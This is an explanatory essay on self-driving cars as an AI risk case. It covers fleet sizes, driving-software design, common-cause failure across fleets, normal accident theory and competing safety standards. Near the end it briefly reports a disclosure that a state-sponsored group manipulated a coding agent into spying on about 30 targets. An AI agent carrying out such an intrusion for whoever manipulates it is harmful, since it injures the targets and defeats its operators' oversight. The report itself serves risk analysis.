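# Autonomous vehicles as a case of AI risk: high autonomy, high stakes and wide deployment

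## What a self-driving system is and where such systems run

An autonomous vehicle, or self-driving car, is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the driving. The full form of this technology is an automated driving system, which is hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without requiring a person to watch the road while the system is engaged. Most of what carmakers sell today falls short of that. A driver assistance system steers and brakes, but a person must supervise it at all times. In a driverless vehicle, an automated driving system does the driving with no human driver inside, not even a safety driver (a person in a test vehicle who takes over when the system errs).

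Carnegie Mellon University began its Navlab project on self-driving vehicles in 1984, and the US military funded most American research in the field until the mid-2000s. In 2020 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, became the first company to offer the public rides in driverless taxis, or robotaxis. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that had been testing in California since 2015, shut down in 2024. Robotaxis now make hundreds of thousands of trips a week, choosing their own actions in traffic at speeds that can kill, so they are a useful case for studying the risks of AI.

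### From sensor to brake

A self-driving car might, for example, be travelling at 25 miles per hour, about 11 metres per second, when it is 40 metres from a crosswalk where a pedestrian stands at the kerb. Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration. Braking at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 21 metres to stop, so it has 19 metres, or 1.7 seconds, to determine that it should yield. After that it has to brake harder, and once it is within about 9 metres of the crosswalk, even an emergency stop at 7 metres per second squared won't stop it in time.

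In the classical, modular design, a chain of programs does this work many times a second, starting with data from the sensors. Cameras record colour and texture, radar measures distance and speed, and lidar times the return of laser pulses to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Waymo's cars carry all three, while Tesla relies on cameras.

Perception software turns this stream into a list of objects, each with a type, a position, a speed and a degree of confidence. One entry might be an adult pedestrian standing still 40 metres ahead, half a metre from the roadway. Prediction software then estimates how likely each object is to take different actions over the next few seconds, such as the pedestrian stepping out, waiting, or turning and walking off.

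Planning software generates candidate paths and speeds for the car and scores them. In its simplest form the score is an expected cost:

expected cost of a plan = sum over possible futures of (probability of that future × cost of the plan in that future)

Suppose the planner assigns a penalty of 1 to braking, for the delay and discomfort, and a penalty of 10,000 to hitting a pedestrian who might step into the road. The expected penalty for keeping speed is then 10,000 times the probability that she steps out, so the planner brakes whenever that probability exceeds 1 in 10,000. Real planners include many more terms, as well as hard limits such as traffic law. Control software then converts the chosen plan into brake pressure and steering angle.

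The planning rule in this example is sensible, but the car can still hit someone because the rule works only on the probability it receives. If perception has missed the pedestrian altogether, there is no probability to multiply. Engineers therefore try to separate perception errors from planning errors, though a single incident can involve both. Waymo recalled cars in June 2026 because they could drive into closed freeway work zones. The recall notice, as quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, cited "failing to recognize the construction zone" (a perception error) "and/or" "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" (a planning error).

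### What the software learns, and why nobody can test all of it

Neural networks now do nearly all of the perception and most of the prediction. Planning combines learned components with hand-written rules, and control is mostly conventional engineering. A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers train it on recorded scenes paired with the right answers, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the numbers until the network's outputs match those answers.

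No one in this process writes down what a pedestrian is. A programmer can check code against a written rule such as "stop before a red light", but the learned parts have no such rule. They have only the examples and a measure of how well the network reproduces them, so their intended behaviour has no complete specification.

Testing can't show that a self-driving system will handle every situation, because tests cover only a sample of them. A network may detect ten thousand recorded pedestrians and still miss a person carrying a mattress, or crouching to tie a shoe in low sun. If a scene varied in only twenty respects (light, rain, clothing, posture, parked cars and so on), with ten settings for each, it would have 10^20 versions. Recordings also can't reproduce how other road users react to the car. When engineers retrain a network on the cases it got wrong, they change the same parameters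 it used to handle the old cases correctly, so every release is partly a new system.

An end-to-end design replaces most of the modular chain with one large network, which learns from recordings of human driving to map sensor data to the driver's next action. Tesla describes its current driving software as end-to-end. The design is attractive because a modular chain discards information whenever one stage passes its results to the next. The perception stage may report "pedestrian, standing" but omit that she is leaning forward and looking at her phone, whereas an end-to-end network can use anything in the image.

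Failures are harder to explain in an end-to-end system than in a modular one. After a failure involving a pedestrian, for example, engineers can replay a modular car's log and check whether she was on the object list, what probability the system assigned to her and how the planner scored the alternatives. A pure end-to-end network has no such list, and no obvious place to insert a rule. The two designs differ less in practice, because developers of modular systems train several stages together and developers of end-to-end systems add separate checks around the network.

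### Who must watch the road

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, which regulators in many countries have adopted. The main distinction among them is whether the human driver or the system must watch the road.

| SAE level | Who must watch the road | Who handles trouble | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | The driver | The driver | Adaptive cruise control (Level 1) |
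| 2 | The driver, while the system steers and controls speed | The driver | Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) |
| 3 | The system, while engaged | The driver, when the system requests it | A Mercedes-Benz system for traffic jams up to 40 miles per hour, which the company dropped in January 2026 |
| 4 | The system, within set conditions | The system | Waymo's taxi service |
| 5 | The system, everywhere | The system | None |

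The levels describe how driving is divided between the person and the system, and they are a poor guide to the system's skill. Tesla's supervised system will attempt almost any road, but it is Level 2 because the owner has to watch throughout. Waymo's cars are Level 4, even though they drive only in chosen areas, because nobody inside has to watch. Tesla also runs a taxi service, Robotaxi, and most of its service areas now have cars with nobody in the driver's seat.

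SAE assigns the level by what the developer designed the system to do, so a prototype taxi counts as Level 4 even while a safety driver watches the road. Waymo tested its new Hyundai vehicles this way in the summer of 2026, with what Waymo (2026) calls an autonomous specialist on board. The Chinese company Baidu did the same when it began testing in London in July. In these test fleets, the system drives while a person supervises, and companies don't always separate such miles from unsupervised ones when they announce totals.

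### Limits, stops and distant helpers

The "set conditions" in which a Level 4 system is designed to drive, including roads, speeds and weather, are called its operational design domain. The domain depends partly on engineering and partly on a decision that the company or a regulator can revise. Waymo's freeway service shows how quickly it can change. The company opened Bay Area freeways to selected riders in November 2025, according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*. It halted freeway rides in May 2026 and resumed them at the end of July. In November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after they repeatedly entered work zones, and the company withdrew from freeways in every market, as Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026).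 Rides on surface streets continued.

A system that cannot continue because it has left its domain or lost a sensor has to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable state, usually a stop. The risk is minimal only compared with the other options at that moment. Stopping beside the kerb of a quiet street and stopping in a live traffic lane can both be the best option available, but they expose people to very different dangers.

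A car that cannot resolve a situation often gets remote assistance first. A distant human advises the driverless vehicle, which keeps control of its own driving. The helper looks through the cameras and might confirm that a lane is closed or suggest a way round a parked lorry. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counted 161,824 stops with remote help in the third quarter of 2026, using filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's ride-hailing companies and driverless passenger services. That is about 4 for every 100 rides, or one for about every 200 miles, the same rate per mile as in the previous quarter. A driverless service thus still depends on staff, who can make mistakes.

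### The fleets at the end of 2026

Waymo runs the largest driverless service in the United States. It operated commercially in three cities at the start of 2025, and Potter counted 15 metropolitan areas in November 2026. In March 2026 the company announced 500,000 paid rides a week, twice as many as in April 2025, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. Waymo provided more than 14 million trips in 2025, and in its review of that year it said it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026 (Waymo, 2025).

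The California filings allow a partial check on this growth. Hubbard found 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, a record of about 357,000 a week. Rides for the full quarter were 3% below the previous quarter, which included part of the first freeway pause. Miles driven rose 18% between the same two quarters, to 33.3 million, because the cars drove empty more often, with no rider aboard for 47.9% of the miles. People on the street encounter the empty cars too, so miles measure public exposure better than rides do.

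Waymo reports that its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The total through March was 220.6 million, so the fleet added just under 4 million miles a week. These totals cover Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, but not Waymo's newer cities.

Waymo discloses less about the number of its cars, and recall filings are the most reliable source. Filings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, covered 3,067 Waymo driving systems in late 2025 (NHTSA, 2025) and 3,871 in June 2026, when the agency acknowledged the recall over work zones (NHTSA, 2026). The June figure covers only the fifth generation of the system, so the whole fleet was larger.

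Waymo's fleet and service area vary widely in size from city to city, which a count of cities does not show. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, relayed Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars around San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles at the start of September, against 100 in Dallas and a few dozen in Denver. The San Francisco service area exceeded 860 square kilometres. Waymo (2026) gave an area of 24 square miles (62 square kilometres) for Las Vegas, where it was still admitting riders gradually in October.

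Tesla's driverless fleet is newer and has grown faster. Texas keeps a public register of vehicles that companies may run without a driver. Tesla had 42 vehicles on it in late May 2026 (Teslarati, *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip*, 2026). By 17 November, Tesla had 1,507 and Waymo had 1,321 (Teslarati, *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever*, 2026). Just over half of Tesla's were Cybercabs, two-seat cars with no steering wheel or pedals.

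A registered car has permission to operate, but it may be parked, in testing or waiting for a city to open. For example, the Bloomberg estimates for Waymo's four Texas cities add up to roughly 500 cars in September, well under half the number the company had registered in November. Growth may explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it.

Tesla's service covers eight cities in Texas and Florida, plus the San Francisco Bay Area, where a person still supervises the car, according to the Hindi-language newspaper Amar Ujala (2026). James reported in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (2026) that in early September Tesla claimed one million miles without supervision, up from 380,000 in late July. On 2 December it claimed ten million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari pointed out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla had not made clear whether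 this included supervised driving. Until it does, the total cannot be reliably compared with Waymo's 271 million miles.

Baidu's service, Apollo Go, is the largest outside the United States for which comparable figures exist. Baidu (2026) reported 3.2 million fully driverless rides for the first quarter of 2026, or nearly 250,000 a week. For the third quarter, Baidu gave distance instead of a ride total, reporting about 34 million kilometres (21 million miles) for the quarter and more than 390 million kilometres since the start. Some of that total was driven with a safety driver on board. In August, when the total was 350 million kilometres, Baidu classed 240 million (roughly 150 million miles) as fully driverless. Its "footprint" of 30 cities includes both commercial services, as in Dubai, and test sites, such as London and Hong Kong.

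Zoox, which Amazon owns, was still running pilots in Las Vegas and San Francisco in the spring of 2026. The US developer Aurora began commercial freight runs with driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston in 2025. The trucks' design domain is freeways, which is nearly the opposite of a city taxi's.

### Against all traffic

These fleets are small compared with ordinary traffic. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with human driving in the same places from 2021 to 2024. People drove roughly 222 billion miles, more than 4,000 for every Waymo mile.

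Waymo has grown considerably since. At its spring 2026 pace, it drives about 200 million miles a year. Human drivers in those four areas drive about 55 billion, so Waymo's share there would still be under half of one percent, even with its Atlanta miles included. Its share is far lower in the rest of the country and zero in most places. For now, wide deployment means thousands of copies of closely related software making a very large number of trips. About a third of Waymo's copies operate in and around San Francisco.

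## Why severe harm, independent action and wide deployment make a distinct risk

Stakes, autonomy and pervasiveness can each make an AI system risky, and driverless vehicles combine all three. The stakes are the severity and reversibility of the harm when the system errs. Autonomy is how far the system chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Pervasiveness is how widely one system is deployed, counted in copies, trips and people exposed.

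Writers on AI risk mostly treat severe harm, independent action and wide deployment one at a time, and each alone has a familiar remedy. Operators can station a person beside a dangerous machine, correct a harmless one's mistakes afterwards, or limit the damage from a doubtful design by building only a few. Operators of a large driverless fleet can't use any of these remedies.

### Harm that nobody can undo

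Road crashes killed 1.16 million people worldwide in 2025, according to the World Health Organization's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026). WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026) reports that more than half of the people killed on roads are pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and other unprotected road users. An error by a self-driving system can therefore easily harm someone who never chose to ride in it.

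NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* estimates that 36,640 people died in traffic crashes in the United States in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles driven. FOX 9's *Minnesota traffic deaths rise in first half of 2026* (2026) gives 16,750 deaths nationwide and a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026.

At the 2025 rate, Americans drive about 91 million miles for each traffic death. Waymo's fleet drives about 200 million miles a year, so it would have roughly two deaths a year if it matched that average, which includes both city streets and rural highways. Because fatal errors are rare per mile even among human drivers, a developer can operate its system for a long time before learning how often it makes them.

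An autonomous vehicle's errors quickly become irreversible. In less than three seconds, the car in the earlier example goes from being 40 metres from a pedestrian to being unable to stop in time. It then covers the remaining 9 metres in 0.8 seconds. A bank can reverse a mistaken payment the next morning, but after a collision people can only treat the injured and try to prevent another.

### Nobody placed to intervene

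*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) calls a system autonomous if it can make its own decisions and act on them without human supervision or control. It distinguishes the level of autonomy, or how little a person has to do, from its scope, or how much the system can do by itself. Designers often accept less of one to get more of the other, as Waymo's taxis and Tesla's supervised system illustrate.

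The level of automation matters more for this risk because it determines whether anyone can catch an error. Remote assistance doesn't replace the missing supervisor. A remote helper is useful when the car's software has registered a problem, such as a blocked lane. If the software fails to detect a pedestrian, it sends no request for help, and even if it did, three seconds would hardly be enough for a remote person to grasp the scene. In *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, the legal scholar Maas (2018) likewise argued that, for AI in general, a human overseer is not always a workable safeguard if the system acts fast enough.

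### One driver in thousands of cars

In *AI Accidents*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Arnold and Toner (2021) listed five conditions that they expected to make severe AI accidents more likely: competitive pressure, system complexity, operation too fast for human intervention, untrained or distracted users, and "systems with many instances". Their example of the last is a fleet of self-driving cars that all use the same image-recognition algorithm, so a flaw in it "could make any of the cars crash".

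They also describe a hypothetical scenario in which a company programs its driverless taxis to slow down when a human face appears close to the windscreen. Its engineers step in front of moving taxis on a test range, the taxis brake, and the company sends the update to the whole fleet. At the time, buses in several cities are carrying Bruce Springsteen's face to advertise a concert tour. The taxis brake for the posters, causing thousands of collisions.

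The engineers had tested whether the taxis brake for faces, and they do, but nobody had tested what else the software would mistake for a face. The scale of the accident also depended on the posters, which put the same trigger in many streets at once. Without them, the flaw could have gone unnoticed in every taxi.

### Fifty failures or none

A hypothetical fleet illustrates how sharing one driver changes the risk. Suppose the fleet makes 500,000 trips a week, about Waymo's volume in March 2026, and a rare situation arises on one trip in 10,000, or 50 times a week. If 50 different people were driving, each with a 1% chance of handling the situation wrongly, they would fail 0.5 times a week on average. If one program drives every car and has a 1% chance of always failing in this situation, the expected number of failures is still 0.5 a week, but the fleet will fail either all 50 times each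 week or never.

| Failures in a week | Chance with 50 varied human drivers | Chance with one shared program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.5% | 99% |
| 1 | 30.6% | 0 |
| 2 | 7.6% | 0 |
| 3 to 49 | 1.4% | 0 |
| 50 | practically 0 | 1% |

The fleet's bad week is a common-cause failure, in which many units fail from one shared flaw or one shared event. Variance, a measure of how widely outcomes spread around their average, captures the difference. For n encounters, each with failure probability p, and with a correlation ρ between any two of them,

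variance of the number of failures = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

The correlation ρ is 0 when drivers fail independently and 1 when a program either fails every time or never fails. A ρ of 1 multiplies the variance by 50. Real traffic lies between these extremes. Two cars with the same software reach a scene at different speeds and angles, so one may fail where the other doesn't, and black ice can make many human drivers lose control on the same morning. But even a correlation of 0.1 multiplies the variance by almost six.

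Whether the common-cause failure is worse than scattered human error depends on how long it lasts. The human drivers in the example would fail about 26 times a year, every year. A flawed fleet would fail about seven times a day until someone corrected it, but there is only a 1% chance that the flaw exists. If the company stopped the failures after one day, the expected total would therefore be 0.07. The expected total would match the human figure only if the flaw went uncorrected for a year.

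That favours the fleet, but it covers just one rare situation. If there are 100 such situations, each with an independent 1% chance of a flaw, the chance of at least one flaw is 63%. Each new release can also introduce new flaws.

The calculation also assumes that somebody notices the flaw in time. If errors did little harm, the first few would serve as a warning. If a person supervised each car, some of the 50 people might catch the failure in front of them. When errors can cause severe harm and no one supervises the cars, the fleet's operator may learn of the flaw only when someone is hurt.

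### Are such accidents inevitable?

The illustration treats a flaw as a matter of chance. Accident researchers disagree about whether dangerous flaws are bound to get through.

Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the Three Mile Island nuclear meltdown and published it in a 1984 book. He argued that accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, operators can't observe or foresee all the ways the parts interact. In a tightly coupled system, trouble in one part spreads directly to the next, with no slack to stop it. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes the resulting dilemma: decentralising a system loosens the coupling but adds complexity, and centralising it does the reverse. A driverless fleet centralises driving by replacing the separate judgements of thousands of drivers with one developer's software.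 This makes the driving easier to study and improve but exposes every car to the same mistakes.

Maas argued that many AI systems may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. Engineers can't fully trace how learned software reaches its outputs, and they may not recognise near misses as warnings. The software acts too fast for people to halt an error. Its developers have aims besides safety, such as meeting a release deadline, and competition strengthens those aims. Safeguards can also cause accidents, because each added monitor or automatic shut-off can itself fail unnoticed or react unexpectedly. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) draws on his list and recommends addressing these factors directly.

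Cars only partly fit the theory. Inside one vehicle, perception, prediction and planning are complex and tightly coupled. Separate vehicles are mostly loosely coupled, since a crash in Phoenix doesn't set off another in San Francisco. But the cars share software and network services, so the main danger in a fleet is that the same failure repeats in many cars, much more than that one failure sets off others. Maas warned that familiar accidents involving autonomous cars could lead people to underestimate how far cascading failures in networked AI reach. He also counted transport among the fields where everyone involved has an interest in safe operation, which could help rival companies share lessons.

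In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) was less fatalistic than Perrow. He drew on research into high-reliability organisations, which avoid catastrophic errors in hazardous work, and concluded that people and AI together must function as such an organisation wherever the risks are high. Self-driving cars are one of his examples.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They reject the common idea that disasters arise from interactions nobody could have foreseen. For example, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that the Challenger space shuttle's seals were a hazard before it exploded. But Kroll and colleagues accept that accidents can happen when every component works as specified, so a model's high test scores can't establish that the whole system is safe.

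In their account of the Boeing 737 MAX, Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's successful record in a military tanker was enough evidence to use it in the airliner. The airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about, and fatal crashes followed. A driving system's record in one city is much the same kind of evidence when the company takes the system to another.

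Waymo's trouble with freeway work zones gives some support to Kroll and colleagues' argument. California's freeway ban came five months after the recall over the same problem, so the hazard was already known. In the illustration, the 1% chance of a flaw and the time the flaw lasts both depend on how an organisation responds to the warnings it already has, as well as on the technology.

### From driving to AI in general

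In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, used self-driving cars as evidence about AI as a whole. She argues that driving software and large language models, which generate text by predicting what comes next, both make statistical guesses based on their training data. But she sees higher stakes in driving, because a language model may produce nonsense, while "a self-driving car can kill you".

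Cummings disputed the claim that automation will remove the human error behind 94% of crashes. NHTSA, which published that figure, had described the driver's error as the last event in a chain of causes and warned against treating it as the cause. Cummings argued that automation moves human error from the end of the chain to the beginning, where programmers make mistakes that go unnoticed until a particular situation triggers them. This fits the common-cause problem because a programmer's mistake, unlike a driver's lapse, can affect all the cars instead of one.

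She added that models go out of date. In March 2023 a Cruise robotaxi hit an articulated bus after its software had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of a normal bus and rejected lidar data that located it correctly. A fleet that moves to a city with different buses may have the same problem. A car that stops because it can't resolve a situation may protect its passengers but block an ambulance, so the effects on the whole street matter too.

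Hidden errors and outdated models follow from learning by example, so we should expect them in any AI system built that way, including those outside cars. The case is weaker for Cummings's claim that neither self-driving cars nor language models have judgement under uncertainty. Her evidence was a handful of Cruise incidents and the language models of 2023, which can't establish a lasting limit. Her count of at least 25 deaths combines self-driving cars with driver assistance, so it doesn't measure the danger of driverless vehicles.

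### How cars rank beside other systems

Fisher and colleagues rated seven kinds of autonomous system. They rated the potential harm from self-driving cars "high", the same as automated trading, and the potential harm from driverless trains and drones "very high". They rated a robot vacuum cleaner "none", though it was highly autonomous. Cars stood out instead because they had a wider scope of autonomy than trains or drones and were less regulated when the ratings appeared in 2020.

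In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) use a more detailed scheme, scoring seven types of AI agent from 1 (low risk) to 3 (high risk) on twelve dimensions. Waymo's cars are their example of a physical agent, a type that also includes surgical robots and industrial machines.

| Dimension | Physical agents | Autonomous software agents | Tool-using software agents |
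|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Authority to act | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Scale of potential harm ("blast radius") | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Difficulty of reversing the harm | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Reach into other systems | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Sensitivity of data | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Total for all twelve | 23 | 28 | 25 |

Only physical agents scored 3 for each of authority, scale and irreversibility, but their total is lower than that of either kind of software agent in the table. Several of the twelve dimensions concern data, memory or access to other computer systems, where a car scores low, so the total depends heavily on the choice of dimensions.

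Liu and colleagues guard against this by placing any system with at least one score of 3 in the highest of three risk tiers. But that rule also puts decision-support tools in the top tier because they may handle sensitive data, so the tier doesn't distinguish them from a car that can kill someone. Liu and colleagues call their scores illustrative and say the scheme currently works best for finance and healthcare.

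Neither scheme measures how many copies of a system are deployed. The "blast radius" score comes closest, but any public-facing system can receive a 3, so one prototype on a city street would score the same as a fleet of thousands.

### What keeps the risk within bounds

Most crashes of driverless cars, like those of other cars, harm only a few people. Even if each of the 50 failures in the illustration killed someone, the deaths would add about 7% to the roughly 700 that occur on US roads every week. That would be terrible, but it is a different sort of event from a reactor meltdown. General-purpose AI agents, which pursue goals by using many different tools and services, have no such physical limit, and the harm they could do depends on what they can access. Liu and colleagues cite a disclosure by the AI company Anthropic that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated its coding agent,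 Claude Code, into spying on roughly 30 targets, with the agent carrying out 80 to 90% of the attack. This was deliberate misuse, but an accident could spread through the same kind of access.

Driving also has a bounded domain. A company or regulator can shrink the operational design domain when a problem appears, as happened with freeways. However, the boundary excludes only conditions that people have thought of, and rare situations also arise inside it. Companies can restrict an agent's tools in the same way, but they have less reason to, since much of the agent's usefulness comes from its breadth. Fisher and colleagues rated the personal assistant agent "high" for scope and "very high" for the complexity of its decisions, with little regulation.

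Autonomous vehicles can be compared with human drivers by deaths per mile, but office work in general has no unit equivalent to the mile. Agents can be compared with humans on particular tasks, but the results are weak evidence of how they will perform on the next task someone gives them. Even for cars, deaths per mile can fail to reveal a hidden flaw, because a fleet with the flaw and a fleet without it can have identical records until the rare situation that triggers it arises.

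The most important limit on this risk is that one update can reach every vehicle. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a world in which people and organisations keep primary control of advanced AI. A driverless fleet comes fairly close to that, because its operator can inspect the logs, ground the cars and change their software. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes a much weaker ability to handle AI incidents in general, with late detection, fragmented accountability and a capacity to respond that exists "on paper only".

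An update helps only if it is correct, and in Arnold and Toner's scenario the update caused the crashes. An update to a general-purpose agent may also not reach every copy. A developer can change a model it hosts for all users at once, but it can't change copies that other people run on their own computers. Arnold and Toner thought that machine learning models from 2020 could easily still be in use decades later, just as old government and airline software still runs on COBOL, a programming language from 1960.

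## How safe a driverless vehicle should be

No driving system will be free of crashes, so anyone who puts one on public roads has to decide how many crashes to accept, and of what kind. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) pointed out that there is no standard definition of safety for automated vehicles. There are now several competing standards, which differ over which human driver, if any, to compare the software with, and over whether a particular dangerous behaviour is acceptable if total deaths are low.

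### Better than human drivers

The simplest standard, a positive risk balance, requires automated driving to cause less harm overall than human driving. A German government ethics commission proposed it in 2017, and the German car industry in particular has adopted it, according to the engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen (*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, 2024). It permits a fleet that kills people, as long as human drivers would have killed more over the same miles.

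It is hard to compare driverless vehicles with human drivers over "the same miles". In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous class of road as on the safest. A new driverless taxi on city streets in fair weather will look good compared with the American average, which includes much older cars and people driving in snow or while drunk.

Safety equipment can also distort the comparison. Suppose that over some distance people in ordinary cars have 100 crashes, people in cars with automatic emergency braking have 80, and software driving the better-equipped cars has 90. The software crashes less often than people in ordinary cars, but more often than people in the cars it drives. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis of one driver assistance feature in which the adjusted crash rate was 11% higher with the feature on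 than off, even though the cars did much better than the national average.

Deaths are also too rare to show early on whether driverless vehicles reduce them. At the 2025 US rate, Waymo's 271 million driverless miles would produce about three deaths, too few to confirm an improvement of 10 or 20%. A company that claims a positive balance on deaths in its first years is therefore making a forecast.

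The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher bar than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting. British courts already use a similar standard, since careless driving means driving below what is expected of a competent and careful driver. But crash statistics don't list careful and competent drivers separately, so a regulator has to estimate how often they crash.

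### Judging each behaviour

The prevailing criterion in the United States is the absence of unreasonable risk. Applying it means weighing how useful the product is, how many people face the danger, how severe and how likely the harm is, and whether a safer design was feasible. It does not require a comparison with human drivers.

NHTSA applies this criterion to one feature at a time, through recalls. Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in 2022 because their software could let them roll through stop signs. The case didn't depend on the cars' overall crash rate, so a fleet can fail on one behaviour even if its overall rate is excellent. Conversely, Koopman and Widen think NHTSA would have to expand its approach dramatically to ban a vehicle for a poor overall crash rate. British safety regulators generally require risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which in practice also depends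 on whether someone could have reduced a particular risk further.

Koopman and Widen consider a positive risk balance necessary but not sufficient. A vehicle must also avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable groups such as pedestrians, children or road workers. It must almost never drive in a way that would count as negligent for a human driver, and none of its specific behaviours may be unreasonably dangerous. They also require fairness, accountability and compliance with the industry's own safety standards.

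The rule on negligence follows the way courts treat people. Forty years of good driving don't excuse someone who runs a red light and kills a pedestrian. Saving 1,000 lives doesn't excuse a homicide either, as Koopman and Widen point out.

Blame alone is a poor measure of safety, though. A robotaxi that often brakes for no visible reason could be rear-ended twice as often as a human driver without ever being legally at fault. Koopman and Widen therefore want a driverless fleet to do better than human drivers on both the crashes it causes and all the crashes it is involved in.

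### A fleet that halves deaths

Suppose human drivers, over a certain number of miles, kill 100 people, of whom 80 are in vehicles and 20 are pedestrians. A driverless fleet covers the same miles in the same conditions and kills 50, of whom 20 are in vehicles and 30 are pedestrians.

| Standard | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Passes | 50 deaths instead of 100 |
| Careful and competent driver | Passes on the total if such drivers would kill at least 50 | Depends on an estimate of how safe those drivers are |
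| Absence of unreasonable risk | The totals can't decide it | Depends on what causes the pedestrian deaths and whether a feasible change would prevent them |
| Koopman and Widen's criteria | Fails | Pedestrian deaths rise from 20 to 30 |

If 15 of the 30 pedestrians died because the cars failed to yield at unlit crossings, and an update could have prevented those deaths, the fleet would probably fail on unreasonable risk as well. It would also be driving negligently. With the update, it would kill 35 people, 15 of them pedestrians, and both groups would be safer than they were with human drivers.

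The decision is hard when no such fix exists. Keeping the fleet off the road would save 10 pedestrians, but 60 people in vehicles would die. A strict utilitarian would deploy the fleet. Opponents can answer that the pedestrians would be dying for other people's benefit. A 2020 European Commission report on ethics supported this view, recommending that no category of road user should face more risk even if the total falls. Britain's law commissions also recommended against transferring risk to vulnerable groups. Operators usually have options between full deployment and none, such as slowing the cars near crossings or avoiding streets with many pedestrians.

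A rule against risk transfer also needs a limit on how finely it divides people. Suppose human drivers would kill an average of two people a year in each of 20 small groups, and a driverless fleet halves the risk for every group. By chance alone, any one group would still have three or more deaths in about 8% of years, so in about 81% of years at least one of the 20 would appear worse off. Regulators would have to choose the groups in advance and wait for enough data on each.

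### The cost of waiting

A developer whose system could pass one of these tests today might still do better to wait for a safer one. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US research institute, studied the choice between deploying now and waiting in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). Their model's inputs include how widely automated cars spread, how they change the demand for travel, how safe they are at first and later, and whether they can be upgraded (Kalra and Groves, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, 2017).

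RAND researchers ran 500 scenarios to compare releasing autonomous vehicles early with waiting. Early release saved more lives in the long term in all of them, and in the near term in most. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of these scenarios.

| | Early release | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% safer than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
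| Years until 80% of US miles are automated | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early-release scenario the cars also become nearly perfect, or about 90% safer than human drivers, by 2035. Waiting costs 520,000 lives. A simple formula shows where most of that number comes from:

lives saved in a year = deaths without automation × share of miles automated × reduction in the death rate

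Roughly 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. At that rate, cars that are 10% safer and cover 1% of miles would save 37 lives a year, while cars that are 90% safer and cover 80% of miles would save about 26,600. Nearly all the benefit therefore comes late, and the date adoption begins matters far more than how safe the first cars are. If adoption rises in a straight line, early release yields the equivalent of 24 years of fully automated US driving by 2070, compared with 12 for waiting. The ratio between RAND's two totals is also close to two to one.

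The same arithmetic would support releasing cars that are worse than human drivers. If the first cars were 10% more dangerous for five years, they would cause roughly 900 extra deaths on that straight line, a very small number compared with half a million. Koopman and Widen object that such reasoning neglects the ethics of raising the risk to people now in the hope that the technology will mature.

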